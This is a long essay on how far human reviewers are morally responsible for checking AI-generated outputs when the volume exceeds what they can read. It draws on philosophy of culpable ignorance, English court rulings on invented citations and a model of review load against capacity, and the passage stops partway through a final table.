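# How much human reviewers must check when AI systems produce more than they can read

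## The duty to check and the two ways it can fail

In human review of AI outputs, a person, called the reviewer, reads, corrects and approves what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. The organisation that uses the system and assigns the reviewing is the deployer. Software cannot hold duties or answer for a mistake, so people and organisations are responsible for what goes out, and the reviewer bears some of that responsibility. Anyone who approves or relies on an AI output has a duty to check it. This is one form of a broader duty to know, which is the obligation to find out facts that bear on whether one's conduct is permissible.

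Checking differs by field. A lawyer who reviews an AI-drafted brief confirms that every cited case exists and supports the argument. A doctor compares an AI-written summary of a consultation with the patient's record before signing it, and looks for a wrong dose or a missing allergy. A software engineer reads a code change that an AI system proposes and decides whether it may go into the product.

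Checking is difficult because of the volume of material. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang draw on a panel of industry practitioners in New Zealand and report that a person with a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while an expert needs hours to review it. They say that the writer of a document once did about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer the rest, and that AI tools have reversed those shares. The percentages are practitioners' impressions in an opinion piece, not measurements, but the reversal is plausible where drafting has become faster and careful reading has not. Some reviewers cope through nominal review, meaning they approve material without checking it closely enough to find errors.

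### When not knowing is an excuse

A reviewer who passes an error usually does not know that it is there, so the first moral question is whether ignorance excuses the reviewer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, but not if he ignored a sign above the button or threw away the instructions he received when he took the job.

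Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, turns this into a principle: a person who acts from ignorance is culpable for the act only if he is culpable for the ignorance. The question is then what he did or failed to do to find out. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines Ed, who wanders onto private land while walking in the woods. Ed is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed well-marked signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them, even though he could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office. Rosen's standard is ordinary prudence, meaning the precautions that morality requires of someone in Ed's position, not every precaution he could take.

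That distinction matters for review because, after almost any missed error, someone can point to a further check that would have caught it. On Rosen's standard, this proves very little until we know whether the reviewer had a duty to make that check.

### Why there is a duty to check at all

Nobody has a duty to know everything, and most philosophers in this debate hold that a duty to know something derives from other duties, above all the duty not to harm people. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the simple example of a driver backing up to park, who should make sure that nobody is standing behind the car because running someone over is wrong. This also explains why the duty is stronger in some roles than in others. As Hartford (2019) points out in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, a doctor, unlike her patients, has to keep up with the medical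 literature.

Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, uses a more exact version, which Swenson (2016) sets out in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*. A duty is derivative if it exists because fulfilling it would lead a person to satisfy later duties. For example, someone who must collect a friend from the airport at 9:30 has a derivative duty to leave before 8:45 if that is the only way to get there on time. Smith gives each duty a weight, its "deontic value", so that saving a life outweighs keeping a minor promise. A person has a derivative duty to gather information if and only if gathering it would lead her afterwards to produce the most deontic value she could. This duty is prima facie, so a weightier one can override it.

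Under this principle, a reviewer short of time should check the items that contain errors, but she cannot tell which those are until she has checked them. Problems like this lead many theorists to base duties on what a person believes about her options instead of on the facts. Smith's main argument is that such theories, at least those built on duties rather than consequences, cannot properly require anyone to find out anything.

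Smith's example is Claire, a manager who must lay off one employee. If Claire investigates, she will learn who is least productive and will then have a duty to dismiss that person. If she doesn't, she will have a duty to dismiss the newest employee, as the second-best solution. Either way, she will do her duty. Investigating gives her a weightier duty, but Smith denies that people ought to take on weightier duties for their own sake. Someone who could promise to feed either one friend's cat or another friend's goldfish need not choose the cat, the weightier duty, when others could feed either animal. Swenson replies that the cases differ because dismissing the least productive employee is the ideal of justice in Claire's situation, while dismissing the newest is a fallback, so investigating has more value.

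A rule for reviewers can have the same gap. If a deployer only forbids approving outputs that the reviewer believes are wrong, a reviewer who reads nothing complies, because they have no such belief about any output. Swenson's reply suggests a fix. The aim of review is to approve correct outputs, and approving an output without reading it falls short of that aim, but a rule based on this aim has to require reviewers to do some checking.

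The duty to check requires reviewers to carry out certain activities. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, quotes Rosen's list of such obligations, which includes asking questions, taking careful notes and stopping to think. None of them requires a person to reach a particular belief, so a reviewer can do everything the duty requires and still miss an error.

### Three ways of not knowing

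A reviewer may know that she has not checked. Harman describes Alice, who spoons a white substance into Bob's coffee while thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. It is cyanide. Alice does not know that, but her ignorance does not excuse her, because she knows the risk. Harman concludes that if anything excuses in such cases, it is a false belief that all is well, which Alice does not have. A reviewer who knowingly approves an unread draft is in a similar position, though a milder one, since she may think an error unlikely.

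Choosing not to find out, usually called affected or strategic ignorance, seems worse than merely running out of time because the person benefits from not knowing. Pongiglione cites the case of Strat, who is building a house and deciding whether to pay for energy-efficient technology. He has heard about climate change and could ask his neighbour, a climate scientist, about it, but he prefers not to know. Similarly, a reviewer might leave an error log unopened because its contents would mean more work.

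A person is deeply ignorant when she does not know something and does not know that there is anything to find out. Pongiglione's Mary, for example, shops at an online retailer without ever having heard of complaints about how it treats its workers. Pongiglione and Hartford both reject the view of some philosophers that deep ignorance is always an excuse, because that would reward people for never wondering about the effects of what they do. They consider instead how easily the person could have learned that there was a question. A lawyer who has never heard that language models can invent court cases is deeply ignorant of the problem, but warnings are so easy to find that few clients would accept the excuse. The excuse is stronger for an unfamiliar kind of error that no colleague or supplier has yet noticed.

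### Failing to inquire and failing to care

Ignorance is usually blameworthy for one of two reasons, and Hartford illustrates both with Bob, whose factory releases large amounts of waste. If Bob never investigates how the waste affects the people living nearby, he is to blame for failing to inquire. Now suppose he investigates and nearly all the findings indicate that the waste is toxic, but he seizes on the few inconclusive ones because stopping would cost him money. He is still to blame, because he shows too little concern for the people he harms.

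The two grounds often coincide, but when reviewers are under pressure, one can be present without the other. One reviewer opens every file, scrolls to the end and approves it without caring whether it is right, though a log of opened files would suggest an inquiry. Another cares a great deal but is on her three-hundredth item of the day and may not check it properly.

Philosophers disagree about whether she is to blame for her lapse. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rosen, a volitionist, considers a surgeon who forgets to double-check a chart and orders blood of the wrong type. Because the surgeon was not thinking about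 the chart, he holds that she is to blame only if she was at fault earlier, for example for not asking for a reminder when she knew she was forgetful. Harman objects that the argument from ignorance gives no reason to excuse a doctor who forgets a chart, because she still believes that she should check charts and has no false belief that skipping one is fine.

Another view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls capacitarianism, fits review more closely than either. It holds that a person can be to blame for something she was unaware of if she should and could have been aware of it, given her evidence, her abilities and an adequate opportunity to use them. The standard example is Alessandra, who leaves the dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school and forgets. Many people blame her although she is fond of the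 dog. Some philosophers think these people mistake a lapse for indifference. The example stipulates that the strain on Alessandra was not overwhelming, but this cannot be assumed of a reviewer, whose opportunity to notice an error depends on how many items she has and how long she has for each.

### Four hundred items a day

Information overload occurs when a person has reason to examine more material than they can process in the time available. It can occur even when each piece is easy to examine. In *The Obligation to Know*, Vanderheiden (2016) considers citizens, who face more news of distant harms than they could ever respond to, and concludes that their obligation to know is limited but real. Unlike a citizen's reading, a reviewer's queue is finite, so one can calculate how much more time the reviewer would need.

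In this hypothetical example, a reviewer receives 400 AI-drafted items a day, and 2 percent of them, or 8, contain an error. A full check takes 6 minutes and finds 80 percent of the errors in the items checked (the detection rate). She has 420 minutes a day for checking (her review capacity), which is enough for 70 full checks. Her coverage, the share of items that get a full check, is therefore 17.5 percent. If she picks the 70 items at random, the averages are as follows.

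| | Full check of every item | Full check of what fits into the day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time | 40 hours | 7 hours |
| Items checked | 400 | 70 |
| Errors found | 6.4 | 1.12 |
| Errors that pass | 1.6 | 6.88 |

The reviewer cannot check everything, even if the deployer tells her to, because a day's 400 items would take 40 hours at six minutes each. She could spend 63 seconds on each item, but the 80 percent detection rate applies to a six-minute check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, is another reason to doubt that such a short check would be reliable. Under this instruction, she would sign off on all 400 items and be formally at fault for every error that passed, however well she worked.

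Telling the reviewer only to check what she can forbids almost nothing. A reviewer who checks 70 items has complied, and one who checks 30 and spends the afternoon on other work can claim that 30 was all she could manage. The number of errors found is a poor guide to who complied, because even a reviewer who checks 70 random items finds no errors on about three days in ten. The instruction also gives little basis for blame afterwards. When she checks 70 items, 6.6 of the 6.88 errors that pass on an average day are in the 330 items she never opened, and she can say of each that she had already checked what she could. A duty this weak is an empty duty, because it excuses failures that ought to be blamed. Wieland notes a similar problem with the duty to examine one's own beliefs, where questioning all of them is poor advice and reflecting "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help.

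Hartford warns against saying that the reviewer owes whatever is possible, because a duty can be overdemanding without being impossible. A duty is impossible if nobody in that position could meet it. It is overdemanding if a person could meet it, but only by making a sacrifice that others cannot reasonably require. The old principle that "ought" implies "can" rules out only impossible duties. A reviewer who never slept could check 240 items in 24 hours, so she has no duty to check the remaining 160. The principle does not settle whether she must check the items between the 70th and the 240th.

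She could work fourteen hours and check 140 items, or 35 percent. It might be fair to expect that on the night before a hospital switches to new dosing instructions, but plainly not every day. The 420 minutes reflect a decision about working hours, and the deployer could change those hours, the number of reviewers or the number of items. A fair limit therefore depends on what the extra checking would prevent and how much it would burden the reviewer. Hartford doubts that any general limit can avoid requiring too much without also excusing too much.

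## The argument that no limit on the duty to know is satisfactory

In doubting general limits, Hartford takes up an older worry. Dennett (1986), in *Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance*, argued that as information technology spreads, people can no longer excuse themselves by saying that they had no way of knowing. Earlier generations had few means of learning about the distant or delayed effects of what they did, so they could act with a clear conscience on a little local knowledge. Their virtue, he wrote, "depended on unavoidable ignorance". Well into the nineteenth century, few people had either the knowledge or the power to have clear obligations to anyone outside their own communities. Now a driver who checks behind the car before backing up also has to wonder about acid rain and the global economy.

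Dennett thought that this exposed a weakness in ethics. Under most ethical theories, it is easy to work out what a walker should do on hearing one drowning man cry for help. He wrote that almost nobody faces that problem any more, because people now hear a thousand cries for help a day, complete with instructions for answering them, and the traditional theories offer little guidance on which to answer. Vanderheiden, who quotes the essay at length, uses it to question the usual account of excusable ignorance. That account assumes that information is scarce, and excuses people for not knowing something when finding it out would take more effort than due care requires. When information is abundant, almost any single fact is easy to find, so the excuse fails for each fact taken alone, although nobody could take in all of them.

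### Hartford's premises

Hartford develops this into a dilemma. Her argument has five premises, roughly as follows.

1. If a person could easily have learned a morally relevant fact, she is to blame for not knowing it.
2. Anyone with an internet connection can now easily learn nearly all such facts.
3. Learning any one of them costs little.
4. Learning all of them, or even as many as a person could manage, would take over her life.
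5. Any limit that makes the total bearable also excuses ignorance that people rightly blame.

If the first four premises are true, the duty to know is overdemanding. If the fifth is also true, every attempt to make the duty less demanding leaves it empty or nearly empty.

The first premise is the least disputed. A fact may be so obscure or well hidden that even someone who cared a great deal would miss it, and then missing it does not show indifference. Another defence appeals to what people can reasonably expect of each other. In *Difficulty and the Reasonable Expectation Account of Exculpating Ignorance*, Lamb (2023) states that ignorance excuses if and only if nobody could reasonably have expected the person to correct or avoid it. On either defence, the fact must be within this person's reach, not just in print somewhere. Hartford makes allowance for people who cannot read, who live under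 censorship, or who could have found out only by paying for an expensive database or putting themselves in danger.

She supports the second and third premises by pointing to how much information is online. When she wrote, a person could search 25 million titles on Google Books and 160 million papers on Google Scholar, and read the local news of almost any country from home. She sets aside the problem of misinformation. In a 2021 reply to her, Pongiglione objects that reliable information is much harder to get on some topics than on others.

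The argument depends mainly on its fifth premise, and Hartford has no general proof of it. She tests each limit that philosophers have proposed against cases in which ignorance seems plainly blameworthy. In one, a person makes a bigoted remark that he would have recognised as bigoted if he had been paying attention. In another, a person is blithely unaware of a massive injustice in her own society. In a third, someone keeps buying a product that does great harm. If a limit excuses these people, she counts that against the limit. This method can show that the known proposals fail, but it cannot rule out a better one.

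### Samuel and the Bethal potatoes

Hartford takes her main example, Samuel, from the philosopher Gwen Bradford. In Bradford's version, Samuel buys vegetables without knowing that enslaved labourers harvested them, or that their exploiters will treat them more harshly if sales go up. Hartford sets the example in the 1950s, when potato farms at Bethal, in apartheid South Africa, relied on prison labour in conditions so brutal that some prisoners died. Convictions under the pass laws, which restricted the movement of black South Africans, supplied the farms with free labour. Buying potatoes made the injustice worse by strengthening the incentive to charge people under those laws.

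A shopper would have had difficulty finding this out in 1958, but a widely publicised boycott brought it to public attention in 1959. Samuel therefore has a good excuse if he buys the potatoes in ignorance in 1958, but a much weaker one if he does so in 1960. He may care about others just as much in 1960, but he could have found out more easily.

These two purchases support the first premise, but they support a rival explanation equally well, because the boycott made the facts famous as well as easy to find. Suppose instead that there had been no boycott, and that the facts were in an inspector's report that any shopper could have read in ten minutes at a public library. Samuel could easily have found out if he had thought to ask for the report, but many people would hesitate to blame him for not asking. This is a problem for the argument, because most of the facts that make the total so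 large are more like those in the library report than those the boycott publicised.

### Questions nobody has thought to ask

One way to reduce the total is to require people to inquire only into questions they already have. Samuel, in the library example, never wondered about potatoes, so he would have nothing to look up. Each person would have a fairly short list of doubts to settle and could start with the most serious.

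Hartford's answer rests on her refusal to excuse all deep ignorance. The proposal might even excuse someone who begins to wonder and immediately assures himself that all is well. People can be deeply ignorant because they hold a false belief, are oblivious, or find a practice so familiar that it does not seem to need examining. In each case, they most need to learn that there is a moral question at all. Hartford concludes that the duty to know must include a duty to look for such questions, as far as one is able.

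This conclusion makes the duty hard to limit. A person can rank doubts by how much harm might result only once they have occurred to her, and she cannot tell when she has thought of them all.

Some philosophers are more willing to excuse deep ignorance. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) follows Rik Peels, who counts a person as deeply ignorant of a truth if she does not believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement about it. On this account, deep ignorance and false belief can each excuse a person fully, while suspended judgement gives her a partial excuse at most. The ignorance excuses her only if it is about whether she has an obligation, whether she can meet it, how to meet it, or what will happen if she does not. This view disagrees with Hartford's less than it first appears to, because Peels defines a full excuse as ignorance that leaves the person blameless for the outcome,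 and Hartford argues that someone who could easily have begun to wonder may not be blameless.

Licon (2025), in *You Oughta Know*, defends a more modest duty. He argues that some people are morally required to acquire a piece of knowledge if they are able to acquire it and are aware that having it would be enough to make them act rightly. His example is Winston, who likes meat, suspects that eating it is wrong, and avoids vegetarians because he expects that they would convince him. Winston meets both conditions, since he could hardly avoid the arguments so well without some idea of where he would meet them. This duty would not be too demanding. But if it were the only duty to know, it would require more of Winston, who at least has a doubt, than of someone who has never thought about the matter, which is the result Hartford wants to avoid.

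### Asking only for what is possible

Another reply is that nobody can keep up with everything that bears on their conduct, and nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Hartford accepts this up to a point. Keeping up with everything would take longer than a lifetime, and much of the information is complicated or disputed, so people may sometimes inquire properly and still reach the wrong belief without being at fault.

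Hartford denies that limiting the duty to what a person can manage solves the problem, because the duty would still cover every free evening and weekend. Vanderheiden's proposal, for example, limits what individuals must know by their capacity to take in accessible facts, and Hartford points out that this gives no excuse to anyone who has not yet reached that capacity. She adds that the impossibility of learning everything does not excuse people who learn nothing. Most people could learn a great deal more than they do without running out of time or mental capacity, and every discovery that kept them from doing wrong would be worth having.

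The principle is even less help when someone applies it to one fact at a time, and the reviewer with 400 items a day shows why. She could have checked the first item. She could have checked the second, and so on through the queue. Every item passes the test of possibility when taken alone, so the principle removes none of them. In symbols, where C₁ stands for checking the first item and ◇ means "it is possible that":

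◇C₁ and ◇C₂ and … and ◇C₄₀₀ does not imply ◇(C₁ and C₂ and … and C₄₀₀).

Suppose that duties add up, so that a duty to check each item amounts to a duty to check them all. A reviewer could not check all 400 items even if she never slept, so by the principle that "ought implies can", she cannot have a duty to check each one. There must be some items she has no duty to check, but the principle does not identify which. When an error comes to light in item 317, neither she nor her critic can use the principle to show whether she had a duty to check that item.

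### Keeping up with common knowledge

Perhaps people need to know only what is widely known. Dennett described a small, shifting core of "temporarily famous" common knowledge, which could serve as the limit of the duty. In Hartford's example, someone who still used plastic straws after a well-publicised boycott would have no excuse, but someone who did not know that almond milk harms the environment might have one. This limit also fits the intuitions about Samuel, who would be to blame after the boycott but excused when the facts are in a library report.

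Hartford agrees that this is a fairly good description of how people behave, but she calls it "morally bankrupt" as an account of what they owe. News outlets compete for attention, so scandals and celebrity meltdowns crowd out subjects that matter more. Even serious coverage favours unusual events over suffering that continues every day. If the duty ended at common knowledge, what people could be blamed for not knowing would depend on what happened to attract attention.

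Pongiglione also denies that common knowledge limits what people have a duty to know, though she thinks it can increase that duty. In 1987, campaigners in San Francisco boycotted foam cups made with CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and persuaded McDonald's to stop using them. People in the area had less excuse for not knowing about CFCs than people in countries where the subject got little attention. Unlike Hartford, she argues that laypeople should not have to discover harms that nobody is talking about, because the search would take considerable effort and few others would treat them as an authority. She suggests that experts and institutions could do this instead.

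This is a persuasive defence of ordinary citizens, but it does not help reviewers, whose job is to find errors that nobody else has noticed. A reviewer who relied on common knowledge alone would look only for the well-known failures of AI systems, such as invented court cases. A lawyer who worked this way would confirm that every case in a brief existed, but might approve a brief that cited a real case for the opposite of what the court decided.

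Hartford also rejects three other limits. The first lets more important obligations and interests override the duty, and requires more effort when the stakes are higher. The second leaves much of the duty to states. The third judges people by an overall assessment of what they have found out.

She draws a further conclusion about blame. When information is scarce, it is fairly clear which ignorance is excusable, because some facts are out of reach. When information is abundant, some ignorance must still be excusable, since nobody can learn everything, but a person could have learned any one of the facts they missed. It is then very hard for that person, or for an observer, to tell which of their failures to excuse.

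### Six minutes and forty hours

The reviewer faces the same dilemma. Suppose that one of the errors she misses is a wrong dose in a patient's record, in an item she never opened. The patient's family can rightly say that a six-minute check would probably have found it. But the same is true of every other item in the queue, and spending six minutes on each would take 40 hours.

The family's complaint relies on hindsight, however. Finding the error takes six minutes only for someone who already knows which item contains it. Before she opens an item, the chance that her check will find an error is 1.6 percent (an error rate of 0.02 times a detection rate of 0.8). She therefore needs 62.5 checks, on average, to find one error, which takes 375 minutes, or more than six hours.

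The same correction applies to Samuel. In 1960 he could have learned about Bethal in minutes, but only because the boycott had already singled out potatoes from everything else in his basket. Hartford's third premise is therefore ambiguous. Looking up any one fact takes little effort, but discovering a wrong may take a lot when a person has to look up a great many harmless facts first.

Hartford partly recognises this, warning that judgements about single cases are a misleading guide to how much a person owes in total. Yet she relies on such judgements to reject the proposed limits, and if they mislead about the total, they are weaker evidence against limiting it. A rule that excuses the reviewer for missing the wrong dose looks lax if one compares the patient's injury with six minutes of her time, but more reasonable if one compares it with 375 minutes.

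Hartford could answer that people are sometimes to blame for their ignorance, however much time or effort the inquiry would have taken. She asks whether knowing a great deal about other moral issues could excuse someone for failing to see how heinous Nazism was, and few people would say yes. A milder case is a reviewer who opens an item and approves it despite a tenfold overdose on the first line. The reviewer's other work that day is a poor excuse for missing it. But neither case gives a reason to blame reviewers for errors in items they never had time to open.

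### Where a reviewer differs from a citizen

A reviewer has less excuse than a citizen in one respect. She knows that any item in her queue may contain an error, so she cannot claim that it never occurred to her to question an unopened item. Volitionism does not excuse her either, because she is aware of her duty to check. Hartford observes that volitionism can still be very demanding for people who realise how much they have to find out. A reviewer can be deeply ignorant only of a kind of error that she does not know AI systems make.

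In other respects a reviewer differs from a citizen, mostly in ways that make a limit easier to set. The first difference is that a reviewer has a defined role. Almost anything a citizen buys, says or votes for may harm someone, so his duty to know has no natural boundary. A reviewer's duty covers only the items that the deployer assigns to her and the errors she is supposed to look for in them. Her duty is stricter than a citizen's within those bounds, but as a reviewer she has no duty to look for anything else, such as errors in an item assigned to a colleague.

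The reviewer can also calculate what share of her queue she has checked, because the queue is finite. Nobody can calculate what share of the morally relevant facts a citizen knows, because nobody knows how many there are. This difference bears on Hartford's conclusion about blame. The deployer and the reviewer can agree beforehand on how many checks are enough, so she does not have to guess, though they may choose the number badly. Anyone with adequate records can later see whether she made that many checks.

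The items in a queue are often comparable too. Hartford argues that if Samuel could easily have learned about forced labour, his extensive knowledge of the endangered Leopard Toad would not excuse him. The example is effective because the two subjects are largely unrelated. But suppose two consultation summaries come from the same AI system, with the same chance of error and the same possible harm. Until someone opens them, there is no reason to check one before the other. If the reviewer missed an error in the second because she was checking the first, that is a relevant answer to the complaint, unlike Samuel's knowledge of toads. It is a weaker answer when the queue mixes billing letters with dosing instructions and she has spent the day on the letters.

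The last difference is that the deployer sets the volume, whereas nobody decided how many facts a citizen would have to cope with. The 40 hours of checking result from the decision to send 400 items a day to one reviewer, so the deployer cannot treat them as unavoidable and leave the reviewer to deal with them.

The deployer can also find out very easily that the volume is too high. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes a way to measure what a company knows, applies the idea of accessible information to wilful blindness, the legal doctrine for firms that suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. Its proposed evidence is that the firm avoided a query that would have taken a trivial amount of time or returned a nearly certain answer. The paper distinguishes this from negligence, in which a firm passively fails to inquire. A deployer that logs 400 approvals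 in a seven-hour day can work out with a single division that its reviewer spent about a minute on each item. If its managers suspect that the volume is too high and deliberately avoid checking, the deployer is close to wilful blindness, whereas negligence is the more natural charge if it never occurred to them to check.

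## Checking everything and accepting less material

The strictest view of the duty to check is that whoever relies on an AI output is responsible for all of it, and that someone who cannot check an output should not use it. This view depends on deployers being able to reduce the amount of material they send for review. For example, a deployer that sends 400 items a day to one reviewer could send fewer.

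The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the view its classic form in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). He imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship has often needed repairs, and the owner has doubts about it. He could have it inspected, but he talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages it has survived. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths, although he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

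Clifford concludes that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He expects a busy man to object that he has no time for the long study some questions require, and answers that such a man has no time to hold a belief about those questions either.

The same answer applies to an overloaded reviewer. The strict view requires only that she approve nothing she has not checked, and she can comply on any day by approving the 70 items she has checked and leaving the other 330 unapproved. Under this view, she is at fault if she approves item 317 without checking it and it turns out to contain an error. If she approves all 330 unchecked items, about 323 of them will be correct, but she is at fault for approving those too, like the shipowner whose ship arrives safely.

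This argument has a gap, because Clifford asks for sufficient evidence, not personal inspection. If the deployer has measured an error rate of 2 percent, the reviewer has good evidence that any given unopened item is correct. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) describes a duty to understand the basis of claims within one's field of competence or, failing that, to evaluate how reliable their source is. This duty seems to allow for relying on the error rate, since a reviewer who knows it could say that she has evaluated the source.

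To close the gap, the strict view needs a further premise, that approving something implies having looked at it. A doctor who signs a patient's record leads others to think she has looked at it, and a 98% chance that the dose is right is no substitute for looking. The premise is plausible for medical records and legal briefs, but less so for routine letters, because few recipients imagine that anyone has read them closely.

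### How courts treat invented cases

Courts apply something close to the strict view when lawyers cite cases that an AI system has invented. The leading English decision, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), covers two disputes.

Mr Ayinde wanted temporary housing from a London council. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house people while it reviewed their applications, when the law only permits this. The council's solicitor said he could not find the cases. The law centre acting for Mr Ayinde sent a reply that the barrister had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in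 search results without realising what they were. The court said that either she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

Mr Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. He did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or support the points he cited them for. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

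The High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The duty extends to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as a lawyer is responsible for the work of a trainee. A tax tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the danger by asking the tool not to answer when it was unsure. The court doubted that this would help much and said that the critical safeguard was to check the output.

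A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and the High Court then referred the barrister, the law centre's solicitor and Mr Al-Haroun's solicitor to their professional regulators. The High Court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, but decided not to start them, partly because she was inexperienced and there were unanswered questions about those who had trained her. It warned other lawyers not to treat this decision as a precedent. Carelessness alone is not contempt; the lawyer must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. A careless lawyer is still likely to be referred to the regulator, because the court thought that a public reprimand would rarely be enough.

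The law centre's lawyer offered its workload as mitigation. The centre is a charity with little public funding, few staff and many cases, and it had not routinely checked the cases that barristers cited. The High Court of Justice accepted that the centre was overstretched, but said this arguably made it more important to maintain professional standards. The court referred the solicitor because of concerns that he had responded inadequately after the council's clear warning and might not have made sure that the barrister was competent to do the work. It did not refer him simply for missing an error under pressure.

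The court blamed only some of the people who had handled the fake citations. It cleared the law centre's paralegal, an assistant without a solicitor's qualification, who had passed everything on and followed her supervisor's instructions. It also decided not to refer a barrister who had read Mr Al-Haroun's material and advised against the application, apparently without pointing out the fakes. He had not put the material before the court himself. This fits the strict view, which places the duty on the person who relies on an output.

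Professional bodies had warned lawyers well before these cases. In January 2024, the Bar Council told barristers in England and Wales to verify AI outputs and warned that misleading a court, even inadvertently, would count as grossly negligent. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, holds lawyers responsible for their work but lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. The High Court concluded that guidance alone had not been enough and asked the English professional bodies to urgently consider what else to do.

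### Why citations are an easy case

Citations suit the strict view unusually well because each one is a separate item, so a lawyer can count them and know when she has finished. Looking one up also takes little effort, and a reliable database of judgments usually shows whether the case exists. Mr Ayinde's barrister said that her chambers lacked textbooks and subscriptions, but the High Court of Justice gave this little weight because she could have searched the National Archives website or gone to a law library. If a search takes two minutes, a lawyer could have looked up all 45 of Mr Al-Haroun's citations in an hour and a half.

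Other errors in a brief take longer to find. A lawyer has to read a real case to learn whether it supports her argument. Checking the brief's citations won't reveal an important case that it leaves out, so she has to search the law herself. The strict view covers these errors too, but the decisions about invented cases give little evidence that lawyers could check for all of them at an acceptable cost.

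People often skip even the quick check of whether a cited source exists. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) mentions a trial court in the US state of Georgia that relied on non-existent cases from a lawyer's filing; an appeal court later vacated its order. The paper also cites an analysis which found that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

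The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, applies a similar rule to authors. In May 2026, it announced that it would ban authors for a year if there was "incontrovertible evidence" that they had submitted AI-generated content without checking it properly (ETV Bharat, 2026). Such evidence includes invented references and instructions to a chatbot left in the text. After the ban, authors must get a paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it on arXiv. A moderator must flag the violation, the chair of the subject section must confirm it, and authors can appeal.

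An invented reference is good evidence that an author did not check, and moderators can identify one without assessing the science. But they still have to look for it, so holding authors to a strict duty does not solve the moderators' own problem of having too much to check. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale.

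### Seventy items instead of four hundred

Critics of the strict view usually object that the volume of material makes it unworkable. Its defenders can reply that the volume must fall to what people can check. In the example, the deployer would accept 70 items a day instead of 400, and the reviewer would check all of them in her seven hours. On average, 1.4 of the 70 would contain an error and she would miss 0.28 of those, so about one error would get through every three and a half days. If the other 330 items were also accepted, unchecked, 6.88 errors would get through each day.

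Even then, she will miss some errors. If answering for an output meant taking the blame for every error in it, she would be at fault even for errors that a proper six-minute check didn't catch, which is harsher than Rosen's standard of ordinary prudence. The strict view is more defensible if it requires her to check every item she approves but not to guarantee that every item is correct.

The deployer also has to decide what happens to the other 330 items. If the AI system keeps producing them, the backlog after a five-day week is 1,650 items, which would take 165 hours to check. If customers or patients need them, the deployer can have employees write them by hand, which takes time and introduces human errors. Or it can hire five more reviewers, since six people with 420 minutes each can cover the 2,400 minutes needed for 400 checks. The strict view does not favour any particular way of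 matching the volume to the time available.

### Naito's model of growing load

Naito states this condition as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time needed to review one of them properly, and C the review time available. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

In the example, V × L is 2,400 minutes and C is 420, so the load is 5.7 times the capacity. When the load exceeds the capacity, either some items go unreviewed or reviewers hurry and miss more.

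Naito has in mind institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where outsiders decide how much to submit. His argument covers fields in which errors can do severe harm and no mechanical test can establish that a submission is correct. It assumes that a person or organisation is responsible for errors. He excludes, for instance, a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, because its caseload determines the volume. A deployer that runs its own AI system has an easier problem than a patent office, because it can reduce V directly.

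His main result concerns growth. Suppose that the load grows by a fixed percentage g each year, as savings do under compound interest, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity each year. After t years, the load is W₀(1 + g)ᵗ and the capacity is C₀(1 + at), where W₀ and C₀ are the starting values and a is the yearly addition as a share of the original capacity. However small g is, the load eventually overtakes the capacity. If s is the initial capacity divided by the initial load, this happens when

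(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at).

If an office starts with twice the capacity it needs (s = 2) and its load grows by 30 percent a year, the load reaches that capacity after ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Doubling the capacity adds another 2.6 years, because the load doubles in that time. If the office instead adds 15 percent of its original capacity every year, the load catches up after about 4.7 years in total. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load would add only 11.4 years.

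Naito infers that slowing the growth of the load helps more in the long run than adding capacity. How much more depends on the starting point. The table uses his formula to show how many years it takes for the load to exceed capacity in an office that adds no capacity after the start.

| | Half of capacity in use at the start | One tenth in use at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Load grows 30 percent a year | 2.6 | 8.8 |
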